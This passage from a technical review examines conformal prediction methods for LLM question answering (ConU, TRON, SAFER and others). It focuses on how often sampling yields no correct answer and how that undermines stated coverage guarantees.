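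They set λ to 0.5. In the earlier Nobel laureate example, "Sinclair Lewis" appears three times in five samples and "Upton Sinclair" twice. If a similarity model rates the two names at 0.5, the sum for "Sinclair Lewis" is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is divided by two, the number of groups, to give 0.4. Its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the score for "Upton Sinclair" is 0.625. The prediction set keeps every sample whose score is at or below the threshold.

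On each calibration question, ConU records the score of the admissible answer most similar to the reference. Another admissible answer may have a lower score, so this choice can make the sets slightly larger than necessary. Wang, Duan and colleagues require every calibration question to have at least one admissible sample, and their proof depends on assuming the same of every test question.

An appendix gives an argument for the assumption. If none of the N calibration questions is a sampling failure, then at most one of the N+1 questions, including the test question, is a failure. According to the appendix, exchangeability then implies that the test question's expected failure rate is at most 1/(N+1), which is close to zero.

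Exchangeability limits the chance that a calibration set has no failures and the model then fails on the test question, but it does not limit the failure rate once a team already has a failure-free calibration set. If questions are independent and the model fails on 10 per cent of them, it still has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the next question, even if the calibration set had no failures.

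The more serious problem is that the calibration set may have no failures because the researcher removed them. In the 1,000-question example, dropping the 100 failures leaves 900 questions, and the calculation would give a failure rate for new questions of at most 1/901, or about 0.1 per cent, when the actual rate is around 10 per cent. The calculation would be informative only if nobody had filtered the calibration set.

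The experiments covered seven models and four datasets, with ten samples per question. At α = 0.1, coverage ranged from 90.2 to 100 per cent, and at α = 0.01 it never fell below 99 per cent. At least 99 per cent of the test questions in each experiment must therefore have had an admissible sample. This was true even for medical exam questions, on which Llama 2 7B's most likely answer was right only 38 per cent of the time. This could be because ten samples nearly always included a correct answer, or because the test set left out questions without one, as the assumption permits.

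Wang, Duan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method cannot verify that a correct answer has been sampled. They also left LofreeCP out of their comparisons, partly because they thought it could not consistently guarantee coverage. However, LofreeCP handles sampling failures more carefully than their method does, because it counts them.

### Grouping answers and adding up their probabilities

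Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (not the Kaur paper on logic programs), went back to using the model's probabilities. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and added up the probabilities within each group. A group's nonconformity score is log(1/p), where p is its total probability. If "Lewis" has probability 0.2 and "Sinclair Lewis" 0.3, their group scores log(1/0.5), or 0.69. Separately they would score 1.61 and 1.20, and a threshold of 1 would remove both.

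The prediction set contains one answer from each group whose score passes the threshold, so the user does not have to read repeats. The paper also uses semantic entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups, but only to rate the model's uncertainty about a question.

The method assigns answers to groups one at a time. An inference classifier estimates how likely it is that the new answer entails each earlier one, and the reverse, and the method takes the higher value. The average of these values over a group's members is the answer's fit with that group. A new group has a fit of 0.5/(0.5 + the number of existing groups), and the answer goes wherever the fit is highest. The second answer therefore starts its own group only if its fit with the first is below one third. Because entailment in either direction is enough, "Paris" and a long sentence about Paris can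 share a group, which requiring entailment in both directions would prevent.

Kaur and colleagues calibrate using only groups in which every answer is accurate. A question contributes no calibration score if none of its sampled answers is correct, or if every correct answer shares a group with a wrong one. A question whose correct answers form two separate groups contributes two scores. The usual guarantee relies on a rank argument that compares one test question with N calibration questions, but here the calibration scores belong to groups. The guarantee therefore does not strictly apply, even for questions on which sampling succeeded.

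On TriviaQA with Llama 2 13B, the new method and CLM both met their coverage targets, and the new method produced smaller sets. The comparison starts at an error rate of 20 per cent because CLM's code returned no number at 10 per cent. Kaur and colleagues traced this to a failed search for thresholds, which looks like the null outcome described earlier.

They also tested the method on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. When GPT-4 or ROUGE-L judged correctness, coverage met every target that allowed an error of 15 per cent or more but fell short at 10 per cent. It also fell short when an entailment classifier was the judge. Kaur and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to the limited size of the calibration set. Sampling failures could also explain them, since they would lower coverage most at strict targets and under the classifier, which accepted the fewest of Llama's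 answers. The two explanations cannot be separated without a count of the questions that lacked a correct sample.

### TRON: choosing the number of samples, then filtering

In the three methods above, the researcher picks the number of samples. *Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calibrates that number as well. Its method, TRON, is meant for multimodal models, which accept images, video or sound along with text, but it works with any model that can answer the same question repeatedly. TRON has two tolerated error rates, α for sampling and β for filtering.

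1. For each calibration question, count how many answers the model gives up to and including the first admissible one.
2. Sort these N counts and take the one at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ as the sampling budget for every new question.
3. Group the samples by meaning and give each answer a score of one minus its frequency. For each calibration question, record the score of an admissible answer.
4. Sort these scores and take the one at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−β)⌉ as the filter's threshold.
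5. For a new question, draw the calibrated number of samples and keep those that score at or below the threshold.

The first two steps are ordinary split conformal prediction with an unusual score, the number of draws. Suppose nine calibration questions need 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 15 draws. With α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the budget is the eighth-smallest number, six draws. A new question is a sampling failure exactly when it needs more draws than the budget, and the rank argument limits the probability of failure to α.

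The filter is then supposed to lose the correct answer on at most a share β of the questions where sampling succeeded. Putting both limits into the miscoverage identity gives the overall bound:

P(miscoverage) ≤ α + (1 − α)β = α + β − αβ

With both rates at 10 per cent, the bound is 19 per cent. Like the multiple-choice guarantee, it is marginal.

Wang, Geng and colleagues tested eight models on two multiple-choice datasets of questions about videos, Video-MME and NExT-QA, and two open-ended ones, MUSIC-AVQA and MSVD. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing. Error rates stayed within the limits in both stages. With α and β at 10 per cent, for example, four open models had total error rates between 17.7 and 18.1 per cent on Video-MME, close to the bound of 19 per cent. After duplicates were removed, the average size of the answer sets on Video-MME ranged from 1.14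 answers for GPT-4o mini to 2.81 for VideoLLaMA-7B. On the open-ended MUSIC-AVQA, it ranged from 1.43 to 2.20.

The error rate varied around the average. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it exceeded 19 per cent for some prediction set sizes and reached 20.7 per cent on Video-MME. A different score, which also credits an answer for its similarity to other frequent answers, reduced the highest rate on Video-MME to at most 16.7 per cent.

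TRON allows for test questions with no admissible sample, a case ConU excludes by assumption, but it still requires an admissible sample for every calibration question. This requirement is easier to meet in multiple choice, where the model can eventually guess the right option. On an open question, the model may never produce the answer, which leaves no count to record in step 1.

In the 1,000-question example, α = 0.1 puts the budget at rank 901, but only 900 questions have a count. If a team drops the other 100, the rank becomes ⌈901 × 0.9⌉ = 811. Ignoring ties, this budget produces an admissible answer on 811 of the original 1,000 questions, so the sampling-failure rate is 18.9 per cent, nearly twice the stated limit, before the filter removes anything.

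Step 3 has a related problem. The budget deliberately leaves up to a share α of questions without an admissible answer, so some calibration questions will have none if they get only as many samples as new questions do. Their scores must either be missing or come from larger candidate sets, which are not comparable with those of the test questions. In a separate comparison on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Wang, Geng and colleagues kept only questions for which five samples included a correct response. This makes the comparison of filters fair, but the results apply only to questions on which sampling had already succeeded.

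### What calibration on successes guarantees

Successful-only calibration sets the threshold using only the calibration questions that have an admissible sample. It provides this guarantee:

P(the prediction set contains an admissible answer | the candidate set contains one) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds under the usual conditions that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable and the system samples answers to all of them in the same way. The questions on which sampling succeeded are then exchangeable with each other, so the rank argument applies to them. But the guarantee covers only test questions on which sampling succeeded, and at deployment nobody knows which ones those are.

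With 900 successes and α = 0.2, the threshold has rank ⌈901 × 0.8⌉ = 721, so the filter removes the admissible answer on 179 questions. Adding the 100 sampling failures gives 279 misses in 1,000, not 200, consistent with the 28 per cent calculated earlier. LofreeCP's infinite scores raise the threshold enough to recover 80 of the 179, which avoids the extra misses.

If sampling fails on a share f of questions and the filter errs on the maximum allowed share α of the rest, the total error rate is f + (1 − f)α. The table gives some values.

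| Sampling-failure rate | Total error at α = 0.2 | Total error at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 28.0% | 14.5% |
| 30% | 44.0% | 33.5% |

The difference hardly matters when sampling rarely fails. But if sampling fails 10 per cent of the time, a user who asks for an error rate of 5 per cent gets almost 15 per cent.

This is easy to miss in an experiment. If the researcher removes the failed questions from the test set too, measured coverage will be close to 80 per cent and appear to confirm the stronger claim. To check coverage of all questions, the researcher has to keep the failures in the test set and count each one as a miss.

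*SConU* (2025), short for "selective conformal uncertainty", added a screening step for a different problem, test questions that are not exchangeable with the calibration questions. It excludes test questions on which the model's uncertainty deviates significantly from the pattern in the calibration set, so any guarantee covers only the remaining questions. A question can pass the screen even if sampling failed on it, for example when the model keeps repeating one wrong answer.

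### A test that kept the failures

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) called it unrealistic to assume that finite sampling will produce an admissible answer to every question. Its method either certifies a sampling budget or rejects the target error rate, and the paper compared the method's sampling stage with TRON's. When the test set still included questions for which sampling had produced no admissible answer, TRON reportedly had an error rate above 6 per cent against a target of 3 per cent, with OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA.

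A small share of unanswerable questions can produce such a result. Suppose TRON sets its budget only on questions that the model eventually answers correctly. If the model never gives a correct answer to 3.1 per cent of all questions, the expected error rate at a 3 per cent target is 0.031 + 0.969 × 0.03, or about 6 per cent.

The researchers who made this measurement were proposing a competing method. They tested TRON where its stated assumption does not hold, so the result does not contradict TRON's theorem. But it suggests that the assumption can fail badly enough to double the error rate on a standard trivia dataset, where most questions have short, well-known answers.

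## How often no correct answer is sampled, and what more samples change

The harm from ignoring sampling failures depends on how common they are. For a single question, their frequency depends on p, the probability that one draw from the model is admissible. If M draws are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^M. Five draws all fail about 3 per cent of the time when p is 0.5, about 77 per cent of the time when p is 0.05, and always when p is 0.

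The failure rate for a collection of questions is the average of (1 − p)^M over all of them. Suppose the model has no chance of giving a correct answer on 8 per cent of the questions, a 5 per cent chance per sample on 12 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance per sample on the other 80 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points each group adds to the overall failure rate.

| Share of questions | p | M = 5 | M = 20 | M = 100 |
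|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 12% | 0.05 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All questions | | 19.8 | 12.3 | 8.1 |

Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 lowers the failure rate by 7.5 percentage points. Another 80 samples lower it by only 4.2 points, and no number of samples brings it below 8 per cent.

Averaging p across questions before applying the formula gives the wrong failure rate, because it treats hard questions as if they had the average p. The average here is 0.406, which would imply a failure rate of 7.4 per cent at M = 5 and almost zero at M = 20.

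If p is 0.05 on all 100 sampling failures in the 1,000-question example, another 20 draws each would therefore produce a correct answer for about 64 of them, but if p is 0, no number of extra draws would produce any.

The formula also requires the draws to be independent once the question is fixed. Ordinary repeated sampling from one prompt satisfies this, but some systems make a random choice once and reuse it for every draw. Suppose a system picks one of two documents at random to include with the question, and p is 0.6 with the first and 0 with the second. A single draw succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If the system picks a document afresh for each of five draws, all five fail 17 per cent of the time. If the five draws share one document, they all fail just over 50 per cent of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves more generally that M correlated attempts with an average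 success rate s produce at least one success less often than 1 − (1 − s)^M.

### Why the gains slow down

Research on repeated sampling usually reports pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples. Pass@k equals one minus the sampling-failure rate at M = k.

Real questions do not fall into three groups, and the benefit of drawing more samples depends on how many questions have a p close to zero. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be 1/(M + 1), or about 17 per cent at M = 5, 5 per cent at M = 20 and 1 per cent at M = 100. This average falls much more slowly than the failure rate on each question, which falls exponentially as M grows, because the hardest questions make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

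*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a general version. If the density of p near zero is roughly c × p^(a−1), for some constants c and a, then for large M:

failure rate ≈ c × Γ(a) × M^(−a)

Γ is the gamma function, which contributes a constant that depends only on a. The derivation substitutes z/M for p. As M grows, (1 − z/M)^M approaches e^(−z), which is tiny unless z is small, so nearly all the remaining failures come from questions where p is around 1/M or less.

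This curve is a power law. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/a) times as many samples, which is twice as many if a is 1 and 16 times as many if a is 0.25. If the curve were exponential, each halving would take the same number of extra samples.

In 2024, researchers who sampled models many times on benchmark problems found that the average success rate followed a power law in the number of samples. This was puzzling because the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with more samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average follows a power law if and only if the distribution of success rates across problems behaves like a power law near zero.

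A pure power law approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Any questions on which p is exactly 0 add a floor, which *When More Sampling Hurts* attributes to the limits of the model rather than of sampling.

### Why p can be close to zero

The obvious explanation for a very low p is that the model never learned the fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this is true, using about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who wrote a given book or who is married to a given person. The study drew 1,000 answers to each question from three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On 56 per cent of the questions, a judging model rejected all 1,000 answers.

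They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether an answer was correct. When they added the missing reference answer to the candidates, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer on about 9 per cent of all questions. In these cases the model seems to encode the fact but almost never produces it. If sampling had produced these answers, choosing the answer the classifier ranked highest would have been 32 per cent accurate instead of 24.

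The 9 per cent could be too high or too low. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that one mislabelled answer can change the result for a question. A better classifier might also find more hidden facts among the remaining 47 per cent.

Sampling also cannot show that p is exactly zero. Even 1,000 failures in a row rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only values of p above about 0.3 per cent. After 20 failures, p could still be as high as 14 per cent. A researcher who stops at 20 draws therefore can't tell a question the model will never get right from one it would probably get right within a few dozen more draws.

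Decoding settings, which control how the system draws each word or part of a word, can also make a known answer rare. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a low temperature favours the most likely words. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely words until their total probability reaches a set level, such as 0.9, and discards the rest.

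Suppose that on the question about the Nobel laureate named Sinclair, the model's first word is "Upton" with probability 0.70, "Ernest" with 0.21, "Sinclair" with 0.05, and each of four other words with 0.01. Suppose also that the first word determines the answer, and that only "Sinclair" leads to Sinclair Lewis.

| Settings | p | Chance that 20 draws all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 5% | 36% |
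| Temperature 0.5 | 0.5% | 91% |
| Temperature 2 | 11.7% | 8% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0% | 100% |

Temperature 2 looks good here partly because the model has only seven words to choose from. A real model has tens of thousands of options at every step, and a high temperature also makes the nonsensical ones more likely.

With top-p at 0.9, the model can't sample the rare answer at all, because "Upton" and "Ernest" together have a probability of 0.91. Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both sampled at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, so the model might have given a correct answer in some of the cases they counted as failures if there had been no cut-off. Few studies seem to have directly measured how much these settings matter on open factual questions.

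The settings that sample a correct answer most often can be worse for the filter. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies power sampling, which raises the probabilities of whole answers to an exponent above one. The total probability of correct answers tended to rise, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more. For example, if the correct answer has probability 0.3, the strongest wrong one 0.4, and 30 others 0.01 each, squaring and rescaling gives the correct answer 0.36 and the strongest wrong one 0.63. Five draws then miss the correct answer 11 per cent of the time instead of 17, but the wrong answer's lead grows from 10 points to 28, so a filter that ranks answers by frequency is more likely to choose it.

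Prompts and training also affect p. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, by 1.1 and 1.3 per cent on two factual datasets.

Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), the share of TriviaQA questions answered with an exact match fell from 63.1 to 43.8 per cent after fine-tuning. But the model did about as well as before when choosing from a list of answers, and the first token of the correct answer stayed near the top of its ranking. The model apparently still had the facts but had become less able to produce them. These scores are for single answers, so they do not show how many of the missing answers repeated sampling would recover.

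Sometimes no sampled answer is marked correct because of the question or the grading. If a question has two reasonable readings and the reference answer covers only one, a model can answer the other correctly every time and still be marked wrong. A confusing name can have a similar effect. One question in *Inside-Out* asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 draws.

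The judge in that study accepted "Volvo". With a probability of 0.012 per draw, 20 draws would miss it 79 per cent of the time and 100 draws 30 per cent, so more samples would help. If the judge had required the exact name, all 1,000 draws would have failed. Across the whole study, the samples lacked the reference answer on 64 per cent of questions and lacked any acceptable answer on 56 per cent. So on roughly 8 per cent of questions, the model succeeded only because the judge accepted a different wording.

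### Measured failure rates on trivia

Hu and colleagues measured failure rates on 8,000 TriviaQA questions in a study that bounds sampling failure and selection failure separately. The table gives, for two sizes of Llama 3.1, the percentage of questions with no admissible answer. As noted earlier, the bi-entailment rule requires entailment in only one direction.

| Model size | Admission rule | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 20 |
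|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Similarity above 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 billion | Similarity above 0.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 billion | Similarity above 0.7 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| 8 billion | Bi-entailment | 17.8 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| 70 billion | Bi-entailment | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

Under bi-entailment, each doubling of the number of samples lowers the smaller model's failure rate by about 22 per cent, which fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.37. At that exponent, halving the failure rate would take nearly seven times as many samples, so getting from 10.7 to 5.4 per cent would need more than 130 samples per question. This estimate extrapolates from a narrow range of sample counts, and it is optimistic if some questions have a p of exactly zero.

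The larger model fails less often with five draws than the smaller one does with 20. By the same extrapolation, the smaller model would need around 65 draws to match it. But extra draws help the larger model even less. Each doubling removes only about a fifth of its failures. The questions it still misses are presumably the hardest.

Li and colleagues also found diminishing returns with up to 20 samples on questions that covered science, medicine and finance as well as trivia. On CoQA, where the model sees a passage that supports the answer, Hu and colleagues still found appreciable failure rates for several models, even with the larger numbers of samples.

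### The same samples under different rules

In these results, the choice of similarity threshold affects the failure rate more than quadrupling the sample budget does. With five samples from the smaller model, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the failure rate by more than 12. With the same answers, about 990 of the 8,000 questions count as successes at 0.5 and failures at 0.7.

The sampling-failure rate determines which guarantees are possible. Suppose a user wants at most 5 per cent miscoverage with five samples per question. At a threshold of 0.5, sampling fails for 1.1 per cent of questions, which leaves 3.9 points for errors by the filter. At 0.6, sampling fails for 4.9 per cent, so the filter can remove almost nothing. At 0.65, the rate is 8.8 per cent and the target is out of reach. Relaxing the definition of a correct answer could make the target reachable again, but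 the answers themselves would be no better.

Differences in threshold also distort comparisons between papers. For this model and dataset, switching from Hu and colleagues' default threshold to Li and colleagues' alone would raise the failure rate at 20 samples from 2.4 to 7.6 per cent.

These rates do not show which threshold is closest to human judgement. Lower thresholds may accept wrong answers that resemble the reference, such as another author with a similar name. Higher thresholds may reject correct answers in unusual wording. Only wrongly accepted answers can undermine a guarantee, as explained earlier, and calibration under the same rule will not detect them. People would have to check a sample of the accepted answers to find them.

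Changing the rule can also help one dataset more than another. In *SAFER*, Wang and colleagues found that some weaker models could reach lower error rates on CoQA when ROUGE-L, which compares wording, replaced sentence similarity. They suggest this is because the passage contains the exact words of the reference answer, which the model can copy. On TriviaQA the model has no passage, and a correct answer is more likely to differ in wording from the reference.

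### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

A change to the model can reduce sampling failure by making rare correct answers more common, or by making nearly impossible ones possible. The effect of each depends on the sample budget. The table shows the effect of each on the mixture of questions from the start of this section.

| Change to the model | M = 5 | M = 20 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 12.3% | 8.1% |
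| p rises from 0.05 to 0.3 on the 12% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| p rises from 0 to 0.05 on half of the 8% | 18.9% | 9.7% | 4.1% |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, mostly seems to produce the first pattern. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that compared models before and after this training on mathematics and code. These studies usually found gains when k was small but not when it was large, which suggests that training raised the probability of answers the model could already reach. If the same holds for factual questions, a newly trained model could look much better with five samples but still have the same floor.

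Their own experiments tested factual questions, and the results look more like the second pattern. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, the source of the questions in *Inside-Out*. None of the models could search for information.

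They drew 100 answers per question in each mode. If c of the 100 are correct, the chance that k answers chosen at random from the 100 are all wrong is C(100 − c, k)/C(100, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers and k = 20, this chance is about 32 per cent. Averaging the chance over the questions and subtracting the result from one gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k.

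Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and the gap was often wider at large k. In some cases pass@k nearly doubled, as with Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets models produce answers that are otherwise effectively unreachable. Such answers may still be possible without reasoning, since 100 failures in a row are compatible with a p of up to about 3 per cent. For a system limited to 20 or even 100 samples, the practical benefit is the same whether the answers were impossible or only unlikely.

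About 90 per cent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. Part of the benefit seems to come from the extra computation alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 20.6 per cent without reasoning and 26.2 per cent when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Recalling related facts helps further. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one.

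The recalled facts can be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of the reasoning traces whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. Some of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question. In a simulation that kept only traces with verified facts, the chance that a sampled answer was correct rose from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent. A system that did this would need a way to check the facts.

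These appear to be the closest published measurements to what a user of a leading commercial model would experience, but the models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them. No comparable curve seems to exist for the leading models of autumn 2026 on open factual questions, so nobody outside the companies that build them can say how high their floor is or how many samples it takes to get near it.

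## October 2025: certifying a sampling budget, or declining the target

TRON set its budget from the number of samples each calibration question needed, which was undefined for questions the model never answered correctly. SAFER, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, instead counts the questions whose samples include no admissible answer at a given budget, so it can use every calibration question.

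SAFER has two stages, each with its own tolerated error rate. The sampling stage looks for a budget at which sampling fails on at most a fraction α of questions. The filtering stage then sets a threshold that removes the correct answer for at most a fraction β of the remaining questions. If no budget of up to M draws meets α, SAFER declines the target and returns no sets.

### A budget with a margin for bad luck

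For each calibration question, the researcher draws M answers and keeps them in order. For every budget s from 1 to M, m(s) is the number of calibration questions with no admissible answer among the first s draws. Dividing m(s) by N estimates the true failure rate R(s), but the estimate may be too low if the calibration questions happened to be easy. SAFER therefore uses an upper bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934:

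R⁺(s) = the largest R for which P(Binomial(N, R) ≤ m(s)) ≥ δ

The bound is the highest true failure rate that would still produce as few failures as observed, or fewer, with probability at least δ. At any fixed budget, the true rate exceeds the bound in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

In the example of 100 failures in 1,000 questions, δ is 0.05. If the true failure rate were 11 per cent, the chance of seeing 100 failures or fewer would be about 17 per cent, so 11 per cent is still plausible. At 12 per cent, the chance would be under 3 per cent. The chance equals δ at a failure rate of about 11.7 per cent, which is the bound. CLM's binomial test gave the same figure as the lowest target it could approve, because the test calculates this chance for a given target and approves the target only if the chance is no more than δ.

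Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, recommend this exact bound whenever the loss can only be 0 or 1. A simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, would give 13.9 per cent here, so SAFER would have to decline some targets that it can meet. With the same 10 per cent observed failure rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound falls from about 16.4 per cent for 100 calibration questions to about 10.5 per cent for 10,000.

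The table extends the example to several budgets, with a cap of 20 draws. The counts for the smaller budgets are invented.

| Budget | Calibration failures | Upper bound on true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210 | 23.2% |
| 3 | 175 | 19.6% |
| 5 | 150 | 17.0% |
| 10 | 120 | 13.8% |
| 20 | 100 | 11.7% |

SAFER takes the smallest budget whose bound is at most α. For α = 0.2, that budget is three draws. For α = 0.1, SAFER declines the target. The observed failure rate at 20 draws is exactly 10 per cent, but the true rate could easily be higher.

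### Why the search needs no correction

SAFER checks up to M budgets on the same data and picks the first that passes. It needs no correction for multiple testing, such as Bonferroni's, because its samples are nested (the first five draws include the first four).

To see why, let s₀ be the largest budget whose true failure rate is above α. Extra draws never remove an admissible answer from the candidate set, so the failure rate cannot rise with the budget, and every budget up to s₀ also has a rate above α. Suppose SAFER picks one of these budgets, which requires that budget's upper bound to be at most α. The failure count in the calibration data cannot rise with the budget either, so the upper bound at s₀ is also at most α and therefore below the true rate there. But s₀ does not depend on the calibration data, and at a fixed budget the bound falls below the true rate with probability at most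 δ. SAFER therefore picks a budget with a failure rate above α with probability at most δ.

Bates and colleagues proved a general version of this for nested prediction sets. Their rule also requires the bound to stay below the target at every looser setting. SAFER omits that condition, which is harmless as long as each budget reuses the same draws. If a researcher sampled afresh for each budget, the counts could rise as well as fall, and the first budget to pass might do so by chance. Wang and colleagues prove the bound for a fixed budget and then apply it to the chosen one, so their proof is incomplete without the nesting argument.

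Another difference is that Bates and colleagues assume some setting has no risk, such as one that includes every possible label in the set. Sampling with a cap has no such setting, so SAFER needs the option to decline.

The δ applies to all calibration sets, including those for which SAFER declines. Suppose the true failure rate at the cap is 10.1 per cent and the target is 10 per cent. SAFER would decline for nearly all teams, but up to 5 per cent would get a certified budget, and all of those budgets would miss the target, if only slightly.

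An appendix experiment may show this kind of selection. Wang and colleagues tested two vision-language models on MMVet, a benchmark of 217 questions about images. If they split the questions in half as usual, they calibrated on about 108 and could certify a 10 per cent target only if sampling failed on at most five of those, or 4.6 per cent. Yet sampling failed on an average of 9.2 per cent of the test questions for one model and 8.2 per cent for the other. The certified splits may mostly have been those that happened to put few failures in the calibration half, which left more in the test half. The reported averages do not show how many splits SAFER declined.

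### Declining a target is not the same as declining a question

When SAFER declines a target error rate, it does so for the whole task. A user who asks for 10 per cent in the example gets nothing, even for the 900 questions the model can answer. The user can accept a 12 per cent sampling-failure rate, raise the cap or change the model. Declining resembles CLM's null outcome but is easier to interpret. CLM can return null because sampling fails too often or because the thresholds it tried remove too many correct answers. SAFER declines before any filtering, so the cause must be sampling failures or a calibration set too small to bound their rate tightly.

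When SAFER accepts a target, it returns a set for every question, without flagging those on which sampling failed. The term "abstention" can hide this. Wang and colleagues use it for a calibration question with no admissible answer in M draws, but identifying such a question requires the reference answer, which SAFER does not have at deployment.

The "abstention rates" in their appendix are therefore sampling-failure rates. On CoQA, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 37.2 per cent with one draw to about 22.3 per cent with 19, and the gains levelled off as the cap approached 20. The 14B version failed less often at every cap. With 1,000 calibration questions, a 22.3 per cent failure rate has an upper bound of about 24.6 per cent, so the smaller model could only just be certified at α = 0.25, the target Wang and colleagues used for their main CoQA results. They used 0.05 on TriviaQA.

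### Setting the filter with conformal risk control

SAFER's filtering stage uses a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) that generalises split conformal prediction. Besides the miscoverage rate, the method can limit the average of any loss that has a maximum and never rises as the threshold loosens. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is the share of a tumour's pixels that a predicted outline leaves out.

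The method chooses the lowest threshold t at which

(total loss on the n calibration questions + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ β

where B is the largest possible loss. The rule treats the new question as if it will incur that maximum loss.

The proof compares this threshold with one that nobody can compute in practice, the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions, including the new one, is at most β. If the questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most β. The practical threshold is calculated using the worst possible loss for the new question, so it is at least as high. Raising the threshold cannot increase the loss, so the same bound holds for the practical threshold.

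SAFER's loss is 1 if the filter removes every admissible answer and 0 otherwise. For a loss of this kind, SAFER's calibration is identical to split conformal prediction. With 900 successful questions and β = 0.1, the filter may remove every admissible answer on at most 89 of them, since (89 + 1)/901 is just under 0.1. Split conformal prediction would set the threshold at the score with rank ⌈901 × 0.9⌉ = 811, which also leaves 89 questions above it.

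The theorem behind conformal risk control requires that each question's loss be no higher than the target when the threshold is at its loosest. A sampling failure breaks this condition because its loss is 1 at every threshold. SAFER therefore calibrates the filter only on questions that have an admissible answer within the chosen budget. ConU and TRON also use this successful-only calibration, but SAFER's sampling stage has already limited how many questions the filter's guarantee leaves out.

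An answer's score is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, the pieces of text that the model generates one at a time. The formula makes no adjustment for length, so a correct answer in a full sentence can score worse than a wrong one-word answer.

The miscoverage identity then gives the same overall bound as for TRON, α + β − αβ. The printed proof leaves out a factor, the probability that sampling succeeds, but its final bound is correct.

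The user has to decide how to divide a total error rate, say 20 per cent, between the two stages. With α = 0.12, SAFER may need all 20 draws, and β can be 9.1 per cent. The filter then loses at most 80 of the 900 successes, which brings the total to at most 180 misses on the calibration questions. With α = 0.17, five draws are enough, but β falls to 3.6 per cent. The filter then loses at most 29 of 850 successes, for a total of at most 179 misses. The user therefore gets either a long list with some filtering or a short one with almost none. LofreeCP's full calibration allowed 199 misses at the same target, and most of the difference comes from SAFER's safety margin in the sampling stage.

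### Results on three datasets

Wang and colleagues used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA and 1,000 from ScienceQA, whose science questions they asked without a supporting passage. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: LLaMA-3.1-8B, OpenChat-3.5 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, with δ = 0.05. An answer was admissible if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. The table gives some of the total error rates, with their standard deviations across runs.

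| Dataset and model | α | β | Joint bound | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 13.2 ± 1.6% |
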